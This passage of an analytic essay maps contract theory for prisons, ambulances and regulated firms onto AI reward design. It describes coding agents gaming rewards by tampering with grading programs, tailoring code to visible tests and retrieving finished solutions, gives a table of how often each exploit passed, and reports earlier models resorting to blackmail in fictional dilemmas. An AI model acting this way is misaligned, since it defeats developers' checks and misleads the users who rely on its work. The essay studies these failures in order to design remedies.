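A government can keep a fixed price and reserve the right to veto cheaper staffing. In the Hart–Shleifer–Vishny example, this veto was worthwhile when cost cuts did a lot of harm and wasteful when they did little. The prison and ambulance studies don't test such vetoes, so the case for them rests mainly on theory. A veto can't cover decisions that a contractor's staff make hundreds of times a day. Stockholm could have insisted on approving the ambulance crews' rotas, but it could hardly have approved every decision to leave a patient at home.

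In training, a developer can make some actions impossible. Beam's developers graded programs in a separate environment, so that the model couldn't carry changes from its own workspace into the checker. The Qwen team removed later versions of the code, which might contain the answer, and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. It then compared how often various kinds of conduct led to a pass:

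| Conduct | Share of attempts | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieving a finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the code's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the grading program | 8.3% | 41.5% |

If the same pattern holds among attempts at a single task, the covariance rule predicts that training will make the first two kinds of conduct more common and the other three rarer. The developer could then concentrate its monitoring on those two. The pattern might also come from differences between tasks, for instance if agents tamper with the grading program mostly when a task is too hard for them.

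Approval is more practical once a model is in use. A company can let a coding agent write freely but require a person to approve any change to the payment system. Krentsel and colleagues argue that people should keep authority over high-stakes decisions. They also note that a company may recognise the need for approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. Approval can also become a formality, as seems to have happened with the maintainers who accepted speed-ups because of an agent's reputation.

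### Customers who come back

A contractor that expects more work from the same buyer has a reason to provide quality that no court could enforce. In *Regulating unverifiable quality by fixed-price contracts*, Cesi, Iozzi and Valentini (2009) studied a regulator that sets a monopolist's price and can see the firm's quality but can't prove it in court. As long as the firm keeps quality up, the regulator allows a price that leaves it some profit. If the firm lets quality slip, the regulator permanently switches to a less generous price.

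Suppose that the firm earns π a period with good quality, π_s in a period when it shades, and π₀ in every later period. Let δ be the value today of a dollar one period from now. The firm keeps quality up if π/(1 − δ) is at least π_s + δπ₀/(1 − δ), which simplifies to

δ ≥ (π_s − π)/(π_s − π₀).

With invented profits of 5, 8 and 2, the firm maintains quality only if δ is at least 0.5. If a dollar next year is worth 85 cents today, yearly price reviews are enough. With the same average profits and a review every five years, δ falls to 0.85⁵, or about 0.44, and the firm earns more by shading quality. Cesi and colleagues conclude that unverifiable quality is a reason to review prices more often, even though longer gaps between reviews give the firm a stronger incentive to cut costs.

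The regulator still has to see the quality before the next review, so it can't rely on a measure such as whether patients are alive three years after an ambulance trip. The threat to take work elsewhere also requires another provider that can do it. In 2014, three companies held 96 per cent of private prison beds in the United States. Dupuis and Sharp found that five of the 18 states that use private prisons accept bids only from organisations that have already run one, and they want to abolish these rules. More bidders would make a bad operator easier to replace. But if the bidders competed mainly on price, they would also reduce the future profit that gives an operator a reason to protect its reputation.

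Nothing in ordinary training on verifiable rewards plays this part. A model doesn't lose later tasks because somebody disliked its earlier work.

Developers could set tasks in which an agent has to extend its own program, say, ten times. Tangled code at the start would then make the later tests harder to pass. Hart's single contract for building and running a prison works the same way, because the builder will have to pay the running costs. But the agent would only have a reason to write code that it could extend itself, and a person might still find that code hard to read.

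The Qwen team also used feedback from users, whom it considers the most faithful judges. It reports a gain of 13.3 percentage points on one private coding benchmark. Users can often tell whether a program does what they asked, but they may not notice a security flaw for years. They may also favor a model that agrees with them when they are wrong, a problem Shapira and colleagues analysed.

Outside training, developers have a reason to protect quality because dissatisfied customers can switch to another company's model. The developer then has to work out what customers disliked and change the reward. This should work reasonably well for untidy code, which a programmer will notice within weeks, and badly for faults that users discover late or never connect with the model.

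### Agents who care about the result

Under a cost-plus contract, quality depends on how much the contractor already cares about it, so a buyer might look for contractors who care. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak modelled organisations such as schools and charities, whose workers may value the mission as well as the pay.

In a simple version of their model, a worker's effort equals the bonus for success plus the value that the worker personally places on success. Suppose success is worth 1 to the employer and the worker can't pay for the job in advance. If the worker places no value on success, the employer's best bonus is 0.5, and effort is 0.5. If the worker values success at 0.4, the best bonus falls to 0.3, and effort rises to 0.7. An employer that finds people who share its mission can therefore pay smaller bonuses and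 get more effort.

Employers can't easily tell a dedicated applicant from one who merely interviews well. A dedicated worker may also have a different mission from the employer's. For example, a prison warden who believes strongly in harsh punishment will work hard at it without any bonus.

A developer can try to train a motivated model instead of finding one. Anthropic had found that earlier models sometimes resorted to blackmail or other serious misconduct in fictional dilemmas. To address this, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude models to give thoughtful advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' misconduct in the fictional dilemmas fell significantly, even though they faced no dilemma of their own in this training. Training on examples that closely resembled the fictional dilemmas needed 28 times as much data for the same improvement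 and did less well on a broader assessment. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped.

This result doesn't show whether a model with good principles will write readable code when only passing tests earns a reward. Blackmail is flagrantly wrong, and a model could learn to avoid it without learning to comment its code more carefully. Later training on tests could also weaken the principles if outputs that follow them pass less often.

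In Wang and Huang's model, training on principles lowers γ, the weight on the evaluation signal. Their inequality implies that lowering γ is worth more when the evaluation covers less. A lower γ and a wider evaluation are therefore substitutes in this model, meaning that each makes the other less valuable, although Wang and Huang call them complements. If γ were zero, the system would already use the true weights, and a wider evaluation would add nothing. In this model, training on principles is most valuable for work that nobody can evaluate well, provided that the training carries over to that work.

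### Revising the specification

After a failure, the buyer can add what the contract left out. The Bureau of Prisons did this with Spanish-speaking staff and segregation cells, and Stockholm did it when it tightened its ambulance contracts in 2017. An AI developer can usually do this more easily than a government, which may have to renegotiate.

Whether closing one gap pushes a contractor's shading into another depends on why the contractor wasn't already exploiting the second gap. If a prison company can save money both by hiring novices and by neglecting repairs, it will probably do both from the start, and a ban on novices won't make neglecting repairs more profitable. The ban could still shift the shading to repairs if the manager had time to pursue only one of the savings, or if experienced guards cost so much that the company had to save money elsewhere to survive.

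In the tilt, closing one gap in the tests always increases the share of outputs that exploit the others. Suppose that, on a very hard task, three of the original model's outputs in 10,000 pass by exploiting one gap, one passes by exploiting another, and one is a proper solution. If training continues until every output passes, these make up 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the outputs. If the developer then closes the first gap and trains the original model again, the second exploit and the proper solution each rise from 20 to 50 per cent. Closing the second gap as well would leave only proper solutions.

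Real systems have more loopholes than this. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained models in simulated systems of rules and added a new rule for each loophole a model found, but the models kept finding subtler ones. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports on people who use AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites programs to raise a score. One said "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes". An AI critic that reviewed each experiment before it began caught many common problems, though others still appeared later. *RubricArmor* (2026) applies the same idea to rubrics, repairing their defects before training.

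The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models become more capable. Krentsel and colleagues likewise want developers to keep revising their requirements with evidence from real use, because nobody can certify that the requirements are complete.

Each revision also makes the result harder to check, because a high score on a measure is weaker evidence of quality once the measure is part of the reward. Yang and colleagues had kept the better judge out of training, which let them see that their model's medical answers were getting worse. A developer that put every good judge into the reward would have to find a new one to check the model.

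### Choosing a remedy

The choice of remedy depends on how much harm shading does, when the quality becomes visible, and whether the priced and unpriced qualities conflict. More than one row may apply to the same service or model. Few studies compare these remedies directly, so the suggestions rest on theory as much as on evidence.

| Condition | In a contract | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Shading does little harm | A fixed price with few extra terms | A plain reward for passing, with an occasional look at the outputs |
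| Shading does great harm, and the buyer can measure quality soon | Payment for quality, or penalties larger than the expected saving | Quality in the reward, with another measure kept out of it |
| Shading does great harm, and quality shows only later | Approval of staffing and methods, and frequent inspection | Limits on what the model can do, and human review of samples and risky changes |
| Nobody can ever judge the quality well | Weak cost incentives and staff who care, perhaps under public ownership | Training on principles, and less pressure on the measurable score |
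| Priced and unpriced quality conflict | Cost-sharing, or separate jobs for the two kinds of work | A ranking of the passing outputs by quality, or earlier stopping if nobody can rank them |
| Priced and unpriced quality rise together | Strong incentives | Longer training, with checks for the point where quality starts to fall |
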